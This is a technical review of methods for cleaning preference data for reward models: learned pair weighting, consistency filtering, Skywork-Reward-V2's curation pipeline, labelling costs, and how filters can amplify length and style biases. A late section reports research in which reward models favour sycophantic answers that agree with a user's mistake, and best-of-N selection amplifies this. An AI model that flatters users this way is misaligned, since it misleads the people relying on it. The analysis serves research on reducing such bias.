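If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and raising the pair's weight lowers the trusted loss. Suppose a reward model gives p = 0.30 to two labels on arithmetic questions, one right and one wrong. An agreement filter drops both. If the trusted set contains pairs that reward correct arithmetic, their gradients will tend to align with the right label's and oppose the wrong label's, so the first pair gains weight and the second loses it. Driss and colleagues found that looking only one step ahead works much worse in practice, so they usually calculate the derivative over a tenth or a twentieth of a training run.

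The test used about 155,000 votes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from language models. The trusted pairs covered science, mathematics and programming. On 6,796 held-out pairs from those fields, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than with equal weights. The loss with equal weights was only slightly below 0.693, the loss of a model that gives each answer a 50% chance, so that model had learned very little about these subjects from the Arena votes.

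The researchers also compared weighting with three methods that estimate how much each pair helps on the trusted set and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. The best of these, TRAK, reached a loss of 0.619 when it kept 90% of the pairs. When only 10% were kept, the losses of all three rose above 1, much worse than guessing, and two of the selections were heavily skewed towards pairs with a shorter chosen answer. The experiment therefore shows that weighting beat some forms of hard selection, but it did not include a consistency filter, which would select pairs by agreement between label and model.

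Weighting also made machine labels more useful. Gemini 3 Flash relabelled the Arena pairs and matched 68% of the human votes. A mix of 45,000 human votes and 110,000 of these labels gave a worse reward model than the human votes alone when all pairs had equal weight, but the best model of all when the weights were learned. In another experiment, the researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, and the weights on those votes fell during training.

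A few hundred trusted pairs may be enough to set the weights. When Driss and colleagues used 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and trained directly on the rest, the held-out loss was lower than when they used all of them for weighting or all of them for training. But weights can overfit a trusted set. With 3,000 pairs of expert questions as the target, the first few updates improved the held-out loss and later ones made it worse. A bias in the trusted set would also give more weight to pairs with the same bias.

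The method also takes much more compute than scoring each pair twice. On a pool of about 77,000 pairs, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters needed 58 GPU-hours before weighting offered a better trade-off than methods that use less compute. To make this computation reusable, the researchers trained a small formula that predicts a pair's weight from embeddings of its prompt and answers. A formula learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters and worked on pairs outside its training data.

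Pan and colleagues offer a method that needs no trusted set. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and gives zero weight to the labels that fit those predictions worst. Developers choose the share of labels to keep, which should be close to the share that is correct. On PKU-SafeRLHF ratings with simulated label flips, the method had a mean squared error of 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training and 0.082 for Co-Teaching, an older method that selects examples with a low loss.

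Most of that improvement came from leaving labels out. The error was 0.072 for a version that compared similar answers but had to use every label, and 0.062 for one that left labels out but didn't compare similar answers. Pan and colleagues concede that their method may fail if wrong labels follow a pattern as regular as the correct ones.

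## How much the expanded data helps and how much labelling it saves

Adding unfiltered preference pairs to a training set hardly improves a reward model. Liu and colleagues tested this on an early version of their data with 16 million pairs. A model trained on the seed pairs plus 12 million more with their original labels was no better than one trained on the seed pairs alone. The score kept rising with more data when they curated it first.

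Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of almost forty public datasets and one on all of them combined, and averaged each model's results over seven benchmarks. The best single dataset, a mix made for the OLMo 2 language models, gave an average of 69.4, compared with 68.9 for the combination and 68.8 for UltraFeedback. The half-point gap between the first two means little, because the paper treats models up to 0.6 points apart as similar. But if adding more pairs were enough to improve a reward model, the combination should have been clearly ahead.

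More data averages out random errors, so a flat curve suggests that many of the wrong labels share a bias, or that the new pairs repeat what the model has already learned. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since curated pairs from the same sources did raise the score. The kind of question may also matter, and Liu and colleagues cite *WorldPM* (2025), which found that more data improves reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones.

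Curated data also worked in small amounts. During training on the 16-million-pair mixture, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier open reward model, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, after 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. This figure counts training pairs, not pairs that people had to label, and selecting those pairs had already required a gold set and several trained reward models.

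### Eight rounds with and without human guidance

To measure what curation adds, Liu and colleagues trained a new model after each Stage 1 round on all the pairs gathered so far. They prepared the pairs in five ways. The first kept every original label. The second kept only the labels confirmed by people or by judges shown gold examples. The third added back the rejected pairs with their labels flipped.

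The other two versions left out human guidance. Both kept the pairs whose labels matched the best reward model's predictions and used LLM judges without gold examples to decide on the rest. One version dropped the pairs the judges rejected, and the other flipped their labels.

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
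| Filtered, with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Filtered and flipped, with human guidance | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered, without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered and flipped, without human guidance | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

The fourth row is the closest the paper comes to testing consistency filtering without human help. By round 8, this setup had gained 2.0 points over the original labels, compared with 6.8 for filtering with human guidance.

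Flipping rejected labels added 4.0 points with human guidance and 0.3 without. Without guidance, flipping lowered the score in seven of the nine measurements from the seed stage to round 8. Judge accuracy probably explains much of the difference. Judges shown gold examples matched 93% of the verified labels on objective pairs. If 75% of the original labels are right and the errors are independent, 82% of the labels these judges reject are wrong, so most flips are corrections.

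Without guidance, the procedure flips a label only if both the reward model and the unaided judges reject it. If the model is 80% accurate, the judges are 75% accurate and their errors are independent, 80% of those flips would be right, so flipping should have helped. If the model always makes the same decisions as the judges, only half the flips would be right. The scores seem closer to what we would expect if the model were repeating the judges' decisions.

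The versions without human guidance still benefited from some human work. The gold set had guided the search for their pairs, and the filter apparently used reward models from the main pipeline. A fully automatic pipeline might therefore score below 74.2. Scores also vary from round to round (the fourth row was 74.8 in round 7), so differences of a few tenths are not reliable.

The experiment covers only Stage 1, because Liu and colleagues lacked the time and money to repeat Stage 2 without human guidance. Stage 2 supplied about 25 million of the 26 million curated pairs, and most of the consistency filtering happens there. The available scores give only a rough estimate of its contribution. The experiment seems to use six of the benchmarks, leaving out the newer RewardBench 2. On those six, the finished 8-billion-parameter model averages 86.1, about 7 points above the model trained on the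 filtered Stage 1 data. Stage 1 had raised the score by 8 points with about a million pairs. The finished model used a later version of the data and different training settings, so some of the 7-point gain may not come from Stage 2.

### What careful labels add

Liu and colleagues write that fully automatic curation did not give them satisfactory results. A smaller experiment on a single round supports this. They started from a model trained on the filtered seed pairs and added a random sample from the unverified pool, cleaned in different ways. Cleaning by LLM judges alone added 0.1 points over the seed model, which they say could be chance. Putting similar gold examples in the judges' prompts improved on this by 0.9 points. Human curation added 2.3 points over the seed model.

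A person's involvement was not enough by itself, as another test showed. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help:

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the pair and a guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

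Before this test, the researchers trained a model on each of the three sets and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from quick human labels is within that range, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger. Annotators got search engines and language models at the same time, so the test can't separate their effects.

The weak result for unaided judges may be out of date. When Liu and colleagues combined all the judges they had used in the project, the group averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the main 8-billion-parameter reward model. Unaided judges added only 0.1 points as labellers in the single-round test, but that test took place at the start of the project, and the combined group included stronger models that joined late, some with web search. Benchmark pairs also tend to have a clearer winner than pairs in the pool. The researchers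 could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on the whole pool, so their finding applies to the judges they used in 2024 and 2025. With better judges, the advantage of human guidance could be smaller.

### Scores of the finished reward models

The finished models, released in 2025, scored well above earlier open reward models on the average of the seven benchmarks:

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
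|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 8 billion | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 85.8 |
| The same, with flipped pairs added | 8 billion | 88.6 |

The first and fifth rows make the cleanest comparison because both models started from the same language model. The older one trained on the roughly 80,000 seed pairs and the newer one on 26 million curated pairs, and their scores differ by 16.7 points. The starting model also matters, since Qwen3-8B trained on the same 26 million pairs and scored 6.5 points lower than Llama.

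PPE Preference, one of the benchmarks, contains 16,000 votes from Arena, each one visitor's choice. The older Llama model scored 62.2 on it and the newer one scored 77.3, which is surprisingly high for individual votes, since GPT-4o matched only 67.7% of them. Memorised test pairs are an unlikely explanation, because Liu and colleagues checked their cleaned data for benchmark text a second time, with looser criteria, and found no real overlap. Other Arena votes may have taught the model what Arena's visitors like. A reward model trained only on a public set of 100,000 Arena votes scored 69.4 on PPE Preference, the highest score from any single dataset, but only 61.7 on average.

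The benchmarks may also overstate the improvement on less clear-cut questions. Liu and colleagues noticed that many test pairs have an obvious winner, and they suspect this is why training on clear, verified preferences raises scores so much. On a private set of human judgments, which they describe only briefly, the main model agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%.

### Training language models with the new reward models

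A better benchmark score is useful only if training with the reward model also produces better language models. In 2025, Liu and colleagues trained two small language models by reinforcement learning, using old and new reward models. They averaged the results over four tests in which LLM judges grade how well a model answers users' requests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
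| Fine-tuning on example answers | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, Skywork 8B reward model (2024) | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, Skywork 27B reward model (2024) | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, V2 reward model (Qwen3-4B) | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, V2 reward model (Llama-3.1-8B) | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

Replacing the old 8-billion-parameter reward model with the new one raised the average by 9.3 points for Llama and 6.4 for Qwen. With the old reward model, Llama did worse than after fine-tuning alone. Even the new reward model with 4 billion parameters beat the old one with 27 billion.

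These gains come from the entire pipeline. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model with a reward model built on the unfiltered pool, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from filtering. They also used difficult prompts from their own preference data, which could favour a reward model trained on that data.

### Tests by other researchers

Other groups have confirmed parts of the improvement. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a Gemma 2 9B model trained only on the seed data averaged 66.9 on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues trained the same language model on their curated data and reached 86.1. The training setups differed, but a 19-point gap makes it unlikely that Liu and colleagues had simply chosen a weak baseline.

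The new models also did well on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the original benchmark. Malik and colleagues (2026) built it from newly collected human prompts and found that its scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. *One Bias After Another* reported in March 2026 that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the benchmark's public leaderboard.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a Skywork reward model with an LLM judge that applies learned lists of criteria. The Skywork model averaged 90.3 on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and the judge averaged 87.2. Liu and colleagues published similar scores for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 91.1 on the same benchmarks. But on pairs that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, the Skywork model scored 64.1 and the judge scored 81.9.

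At least one later system, *Skill-RM* (2026), scores slightly higher than the Skywork model. It uses Qwen3.5-27B as a judge and averages 86.2 across RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objective answers. The Skywork model averages 85.6 with less than a third as many parameters.

The advantage was much smaller in a test of whether reward models can adapt to what a user asks for. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave 24 reward models sets of four answers to the same question, each in a different style, and wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about "armed robbery", they wrote one prompt for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A good reward model should change its ranking of the answers when the prompt changes.

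| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 64.7% |

The new Llama model beat its predecessor by only 3.3 points, compared with about 16 on the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. It also scored below the Qwen model, which it had beaten easily on those benchmarks. The Qwen model had the best pairwise accuracy of all 24 models, but it picked the right answer from a set of four only 49% of the time, where guessing would get 25%.

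Language models wrote all the prompts and answers in this test, so the ranking might change with real users. Because Zhou and Li kept the answers correct and varied only their style, the small gain is consistent with the large ones on factual and safety questions. It suggests that the models learned much less from the curated data about fitting an answer to the person asking than about accuracy and safety.

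### What the human labels cost

The annotation took Liu and colleagues about nine months. A team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Over 39 weeks, that comes to 78,000 to 117,000 labels. Liu and colleagues report only that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but at 3,000 a week, half a million labels would have taken more than three years. In their budgeting advice, they also estimate that a developer needs roughly 100,000 gold pairs.

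Each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, so the total was probably between $8,000 and $82,000. The true cost of the labour was higher, because some researchers labelled pairs without extra pay.

With about 100,000 human labels and 26 million curated pairs, there is one human label for every 260 pairs. At one minute a pair, those labels would take about 1,700 hours, compared with 670,000 hours to check the whole pool of 40 million pairs. But this comparison overstates the labour saved, since no developer would need to check the whole pool to get a good reward model.

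A fairer measure would be the number of human labels needed to train an equally good reward model without machine-selected data. Liu and colleagues don't report this number. They trained a gold reward model on human-verified pairs alone, but did not publish its benchmark scores or show how such a model improves with more human labels. In their semi-supervised experiments, He and colleagues did make such a comparison, but with much smaller datasets, so the savings they found can't be carried over to this pipeline.

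### Planning a budget

Liu and colleagues estimate the cost of curation as the sum of three parts:

B ≈ c_gold × N_gold + c_silver × N_silver + c_filter × N_filter

Here B is the budget, each N is a number of pairs, and each c is a cost per pair. The researchers illustrate the formula with a budget of $50,000 and assumed costs of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01 per pair.

Their example doesn't add up. They spend $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and the other $25,000 on 500,000 silver labels, then add several million filtered pairs for which no money remains. Filtering three million pairs would bring the total to $80,000. The following plan stays within the budget:

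| Type of pair | Number | Cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 50,000 | $0.50 | $25,000 |
| Silver | 200,000 | $0.05 | $10,000 |
| Filtered | 1,500,000 | $0.01 | $15,000 |
| All pairs | 1,750,000 | | $50,000 |

The example's goal is to match the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, which averaged about 73.5 on six benchmarks. This plan may well be enough, since the filtered data from the first round of Stage 1 produced a model that scored 74.0. But the 290,000 pairs the researchers cite as sufficient came from a pipeline with about twice as many gold labels, so a filter built on 50,000 could be less accurate.

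The cost of filtering depends mostly on how often a judge has to label a pair. If reward model scores cost almost nothing and a judge's label costs $0.05, $0.01 per pair pays for judging one pair in five. In the running example, the label and the model disagree on 35% of the pairs, so the fallback rule would cost about $0.0175 per pair. A rule that uses only the two reward models would be far cheaper.

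Developers also pay to filter the pairs they end up discarding. At $0.01 each, filtering the 39 million pairs that remained after Stage 1 would cost $390,000, several times the likely cost of the human labels. Consistency filtering saves much human time, but the machine work can become the main expense when the pool is very large.

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers stop adding curated pairs when another million adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points. By the rough estimate above, Stage 2 gained 7 points from 25 million pairs, an average of 0.28 points per million. The early pairs probably contributed more than the later ones, so a developer who followed this rule would have stopped well before 26 million.

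## How filtering can reinforce the model's biases

A consistency filter can make labels more accurate on average and still make a dataset more one-sided. The argument that a filtering model passes on its own biases has four premises:

1. The model's errors are systematic. For example, it prefers the longer answer even on pairs where the shorter one is better.
2. The filter keeps wrong labels that match this preference and drops right labels that contradict it.
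3. The next reward model learns from the pairs that remain, and so picks up the preference.
4. Nothing else in the process corrects it, and the new model may go on to filter more data.

Answer length is a well-known example. *Patterning in Practice* cites Singhal and colleagues' finding that the longer answer is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. This imbalance is mild, but reward models trained on such data showed a strong correlation between length and reward. Some of the imbalance may be justified, because a longer answer often covers more of what the user asked. A good filter would therefore keep the longer answer as the chosen one as often as it is better, which may not be half the time.

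### A worked example with answer length

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 pairs, the longer answer is better in 60% and the shorter answer is better in the rest. The labels are right on 75% of the pairs in each group. The reward model is right on 95% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and 55% of those where the shorter answer is better, or 79% overall. Within each group, its errors are independent of the errors in the labels.

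| | Longer answer better | Shorter answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels before filtering | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong labels before filtering | 300 | 200 |
| Right labels kept | 855 | 330 |
| Wrong labels kept | 15 | 90 |

Filtering raises label accuracy from 75% to 92% (1,185 of the 1,290 remaining labels are right), but it also raises the share of labels that favour the longer answer from 55% to 73%. The correct share is 60%. The original share was lower because random errors pull any share towards 50%, and the filtered share is too high. A reward model whose only input was length would learn a margin of 0.20 for the longer answer from the original labels and 1.01 from the filtered ones, while the correct margin is 0.41.

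Filtering also makes the remaining errors more one-sided. Of the 500 wrong labels in the pool, 200 favoured the longer answer. After filtering, 105 wrong labels remain, and 90 of them favour the longer answer. Errors that mostly favour longer answers do not average out as the dataset grows, so average accuracy can improve while the bias gets worse.

### What the original labels can correct

The argument that filtering reinforces bias is weakened by the fact that the labels in the pool contain information the filtering model lacks. In the example, the kept labels are more accurate than before filtering in both groups, at 98% for pairs whose better answer is longer and 79% for the others. A reward model that judges substance well would learn from better labels on short answers too. Filtering does the most damage to a model that relies on length when substance is hard to judge.

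Filtering makes the labels in a group less accurate only if the model is wrong on more than half of that group. Most of the remaining labels are wrong only if the model's accuracy on the group is below 1 − a, where a is the accuracy of the original labels. If 75% of the original labels are right, the model's accuracy would have to be below 25%. Pseudo-labels, however, are mostly wrong whenever the model's accuracy is below 50%.

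Some reward models often rank answers wrongly when style and correctness conflict. *Patterning in Practice* tested a Gemma 2 9B reward model trained on the Skywork seed data. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the model ranked 42.4% correctly overall, 29.9% in chat and 21.4% in mathematics. Suppose this model filtered pairs like the mathematical ones by keeping only the labels it agreed with. If 75% of the original labels were right and their errors were independent of the model's, only 45% of the kept labels would be right. RM-Bench deliberately includes pairs where style and correctness conflict, so an ordinary pool should contain far fewer of them.

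Bias in the original labels can also strengthen the model's bias. Suppose that, among pairs of equally good answers, raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time and the model scores it higher 60% of the time. Filtering keeps the pairs on which they agree, which multiplies the two odds together, so 65% of the kept labels favour the longer answer. If a new model reproduces that share and filters the original pool again, the share rises to 69%, and after a third round to 73%.

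If the raters leaned towards the shorter answer by the same amount, the share would instead fall to 55% and then 50%. If they were evenly split, it would stay at 60%. So repeated filtering removes a bias only when the raters lean the other way, which is unlikely if the model learned the bias from similar raters.

Removing contradictory labels can also make a reward model less dependent on style. In their first experiments, Liu and colleagues noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format. When two groups of raters contradict each other on substance, format may be the only pattern that fits both sets of labels. The researchers give no figures and say they had not studied the effect enough.

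### Whether a second model or a judge restores the balance

The Skywork pipeline does not rely on a single reward model, so the fourth premise does not hold as stated. The example shows how much other checks could help. In the table, the unbiased second reward model is right on 80% of each group, and the unbiased judges are right on 93%. The biased versions are as accurate as the filtering model, at 95% on one group and 55% on the other. All errors are independent within each group.

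| Procedure | Pairs kept | Labels that are right | Labels that favour the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2,000 | 75% | 55% |
| Biased reward model alone | 1,290 | 92% | 73% |
| Unbiased second model must also agree | 969 | 98% | 72% |
| Biased second model must also agree | 1,035 | 96% | 82% |
| Unbiased judges review the rejected pairs | 1,611 | 92% | 62% |
| Biased judges review the rejected pairs | 1,545 | 89% | 67% |

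A veto can only remove pairs, so it cannot restore the 270 correct labels for short answers that the biased model dropped. Even an unbiased second model leaves the share almost unchanged, although it cuts the wrong labels that favour the longer answer from 90 to 18. Judges who review the rejected pairs can restore the correctly labelled ones, and if the judges are unbiased, the share returns to nearly 60%.

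By this reasoning, the fallback rule in Stage 2 protects better against a lopsided dataset than the gold reward model's veto does, even though the veto produces more accurate labels. The five million pairs that seem to have passed because both reward models agreed with them would be the most exposed to a bias the models share.

This protection depends on the judges having different biases. They may instead share a bias toward long, formatted answers with the annotators who labelled their gold examples, or with the language models that wrote much of the pool.

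### Reward models trained on their own labels

Self-training directly tests whether filtering reinforces a reward model's biases, because the model labels the new data itself. He et al. report separate RewardBench scores for ordinary chat and Chat Hard. They explain that longer answers tend to win in ordinary chat and simpler ones in Chat Hard, so a growing bias toward length should raise the first score and lower the second. The table shows accuracy on Chat Hard in per cent.

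| Stage | PairRM | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on preferences in this experiment | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| After the labelled subset | no labelled subset | 40.8 | 36.0 |
| Round 1 of pseudo-labels | 43.2 | 52.9 | 37.1 |
| Round 2 | 38.4 | 64.0 | 37.1 |
| Round 3 | 43.0 | 59.2 | 35.7 |
| Trained on all the real labels | not tested | 65.4 | 37.5 |

PairRM's results best fit the worry that filtering reinforces a model's biases. Its overall score rose from 58.0 to 70.1, but its Chat Hard score fell from 53.3 to 43.0, which is worse than guessing. Its score on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 90.2 to 91.5. The overall gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 39.8 to 88.9. That increase alone adds 12.3 points to the four-category average, slightly more than the overall gain of 12.1. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so a change of two or three points could be due to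 chance, but a ten-point fall is unlikely to be.

The other two models had already lost accuracy on Chat Hard when they trained on real labels. Gemma-2B's accuracy barely changed when it then trained on pseudo-labels, and it scored no higher when trained on every real label. Its bias came either from the dataset or from the model being too small to learn both kinds of preference. Llama3-8B recovered during self-training and ended 18 points above its score after training on the labelled subset. He and colleagues suggest that a larger model can more easily satisfy the opposed preferences in the two chat categories.

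PairRM was also the only one of the three models trained without human-labelled pairs during the experiment. The other two trained on their labelled subset again in every round, which may have kept their pseudo-labels from drifting. But PairRM was much smaller, had a different design and used a different dataset, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

Researchers call it confirmation bias when a model trains on its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. Self-training can also remove a bias. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for better content and 1 point for greater length, and the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. The margin for the better answer is 3 when it is longer and 1 when it is shorter, so every pseudo-label is right. Length does not predict these labels, so a new model trained from scratch on all of them would not learn to favor longer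 answers.

A confidence threshold can undo this benefit. With a threshold of 0.8, as He and colleagues used, a pair needs a margin of at least 1.39 to pass, so only pairs whose better answer is longer would remain. Every label would still be right, but the new model could fit them by rewarding either content or length. If the original model gave 3 points for length instead of 1, every pseudo-label would favour the longer answer even without a threshold.

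Self-training therefore removes a bias when the labels are based on substance and the pool contains enough pairs in which substance and length conflict. A strict threshold tends to remove exactly those pairs, whether the labels are new or existing.

### The human audit of Skywork's filter

Liu and colleagues directly tested whether their filter spreads systematic errors. People judged random samples of the pairs it kept and the pairs it flipped. The table shows the share of the resulting labels they agreed with.

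| Reward model used as filter | Kept labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (2024) | 72% | 61% |
| Both 2024 models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models | 86% | 92% |

Decisions based on the new models are much better than those based on the old ones. Only 60% of flips based on the two 2024 models were right, and the rest would have introduced new errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that their filter reduces systematic errors instead of amplifying them.

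The audit cannot settle that question. The appendix gives neither the number of pairs judged nor a breakdown by length, style or topic. In the worked example, 92% of the kept labels were right, compared with 86% in the audit, yet 86% of the remaining errors favoured the longer answer. A filter with no length bias could have the same average accuracy.

The figures also suggest that the labels and the models share errors. If their errors were independent and most original labels were right, people should agree with kept labels more often than with flipped ones, because both the original labeller and the model support a kept label, while only the model supports a flipped one. For example, if 75% of the original labels were right and the gold reward model was right on 84.5% of the pairs, independent errors would leave 94% of the kept labels and 65% of the flipped ones right. In the audit, people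 agreed with 84% of the kept labels and 88% of the flipped ones.

Those figures fit the same two accuracies only if the label and the model are both wrong on 14% of all pairs, compared with about 4% by chance. Otherwise, fewer than half of the original labels in the pool were right. Difficult pairs could cause many shared errors without any shared bias toward length or style, so this calculation does not show which biases the filter has, if any.

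### Style bias in the finished models

RM-Bench gives better evidence on style because it reports accuracy separately for pairs where style helps and pairs where it misleads. Liu and colleagues published these results for reward models of different sizes.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
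| V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| V2, Qwen3-4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B with flipped pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 86.5% of the hard pairs correctly, compared with 49.3% for its 2024 predecessor. If the pipeline had mainly reinforced a preference for long, formatted answers, this score should have fallen. So the full pipeline more than offset any bias from the filter on this test, at least in the largest Llama model.

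Smaller models trained on the same pairs remained sensitive to style. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 35.5 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, while the gap for the largest Llama model was 10.5 points. Size is only part of the explanation, because Qwen3-8B had a gap of 21.8 points, about the same as the 2024 Llama model. The curated data evidently contains enough information for a model to learn to judge substance over style, but a less capable model may still rely on style.

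In the worked example, 78% of the flipped labels would favour the longer answer, so adding them would strengthen the bias. But adding flipped pairs to the real training data raised the score on hard pairs by 7 points, the largest gain at any level. The real flips therefore probably don't have a strong style bias, although the extra data may have helped for other reasons. Liu and colleagues say they did not rigorously verify the flipped pool.

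The models' developers reported these results, and RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. The improvement was much smaller in Zhou and Li's independent test, where the best style depended on the prompt.

### Biases that begin with the raters

A preference that people share with the model is harder to catch than one that only the model has. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

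In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of N answers. Picking from more answers made a sycophantic result more likely on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less likely on the other prompts.

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the only pairs that can directly move the two groups' scores apart. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. The bias in the labels is the average of the log-odds:

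B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average if and only if B is above zero. B can be below zero even when raters prefer agreement on most pairs. For example, if P is 0.6 on nine pairs and 0.02 on a tenth, B is slightly below zero, because the raters' strong preference for the correction on the tenth pair outweighs their mild preferences for agreement on the other nine.

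A filter that also leans towards agreement removes some of the labels that keep B low, because it drops pairs where a rater correctly prefers the correction and the model does not. The original labels do little to prevent this if the bias came from the raters.

Working conditions might also bias raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer warm, validating answers. If stressed raters provide a fraction f of the labels, and stress raises their probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the probability over all labels rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, it rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and a reward model that fits the labels learns a margin of 0.12.

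Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. It only measures the shift more precisely, and it adds less precision when raters influence or resemble one another. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their ratings have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Filtering could double the margin from 0.12 to 0.24. If the filtering model learned from raters with the same shift and scores the validating answer higher on 53% of these pairs, that answer is the preferred one in 56% of the kept labels. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer instead of the other by e^(margin/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. With λ = 0.1, a margin of 0.12 multiplies the odds by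 about 3.3, and a margin of 0.24 by about 11.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they do not measure such a shift in real preference data. Most of the evidence they cite about stress comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how often people who compare answers work under similar conditions. Their arithmetic also applies to any other preference that many raters share, including one that written guidelines encourage.

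### Auditing the pairs that pass

A biased filter is easier to detect if developers record which answer each wrong label favours, as well as counting the errors. In the worked example, a random sample of 200 kept pairs would contain about 16 wrong labels, and about 14 of those would favour the longer answer. Checking the sample would cost between $20 and $140 at Skywork's annotation price of $0.10 to $0.70 per label. Breaking the results down by style and topic too would require a larger sample, because 16 errors spread over ten topics leave one or two in each.

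The people who check the sample need to be free of the bias they are looking for. Even careful annotators can favour a detailed answer because it looks well researched. Developers can reduce this risk by rewriting both answers to a similar length and format before anyone compares them, as RM-Bench does for its normal pairs.

Fresh human labels are most useful for finding shared errors when they cover pairs on which the models and the existing label agree. Skywork's search and RLTHF both focus on pairs that look doubtful, which saves effort but can miss mistakes the models make with high confidence.

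Checking agreed pairs is a slow way to repair a dataset. In the example, 945 kept labels favour the longer answer and 90 of them are wrong, so a reviewer would find one error in every ten or eleven checks. With millions of pairs, reviewers cannot correct every label, but they can measure the bias from a sample, add the pairs they corrected to the gold set, and retrain the filter.

### Reweighting the training pairs

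Developers can also use a measured bias to reweight the data. If an audit of the original pool showed that the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, they could give the 345 kept labels that favour the shorter answer a weight of 1.83. Labels that favour the longer answer would then make up 60% of the total weight instead of 73%, but the 90 that do so wrongly would remain.

*Patterning in Practice* uses a more precise kind of reweighting called patterning. It starts from a trained reward model and proceeds in four steps:

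1. Sample many slightly altered versions of the model, and record each version's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs.
2. Estimate how extra weight on each training pair would change the benchmark losses. If versions that fit the training pair better also tend to fit the hard pairs better, extra weight on it should lower the loss on hard pairs.
3. Choose a target that raises the loss on easy pairs, where style helps, and lowers it on hard pairs, where style misleads. Calculate the smallest overall change in weights that should produce this result.
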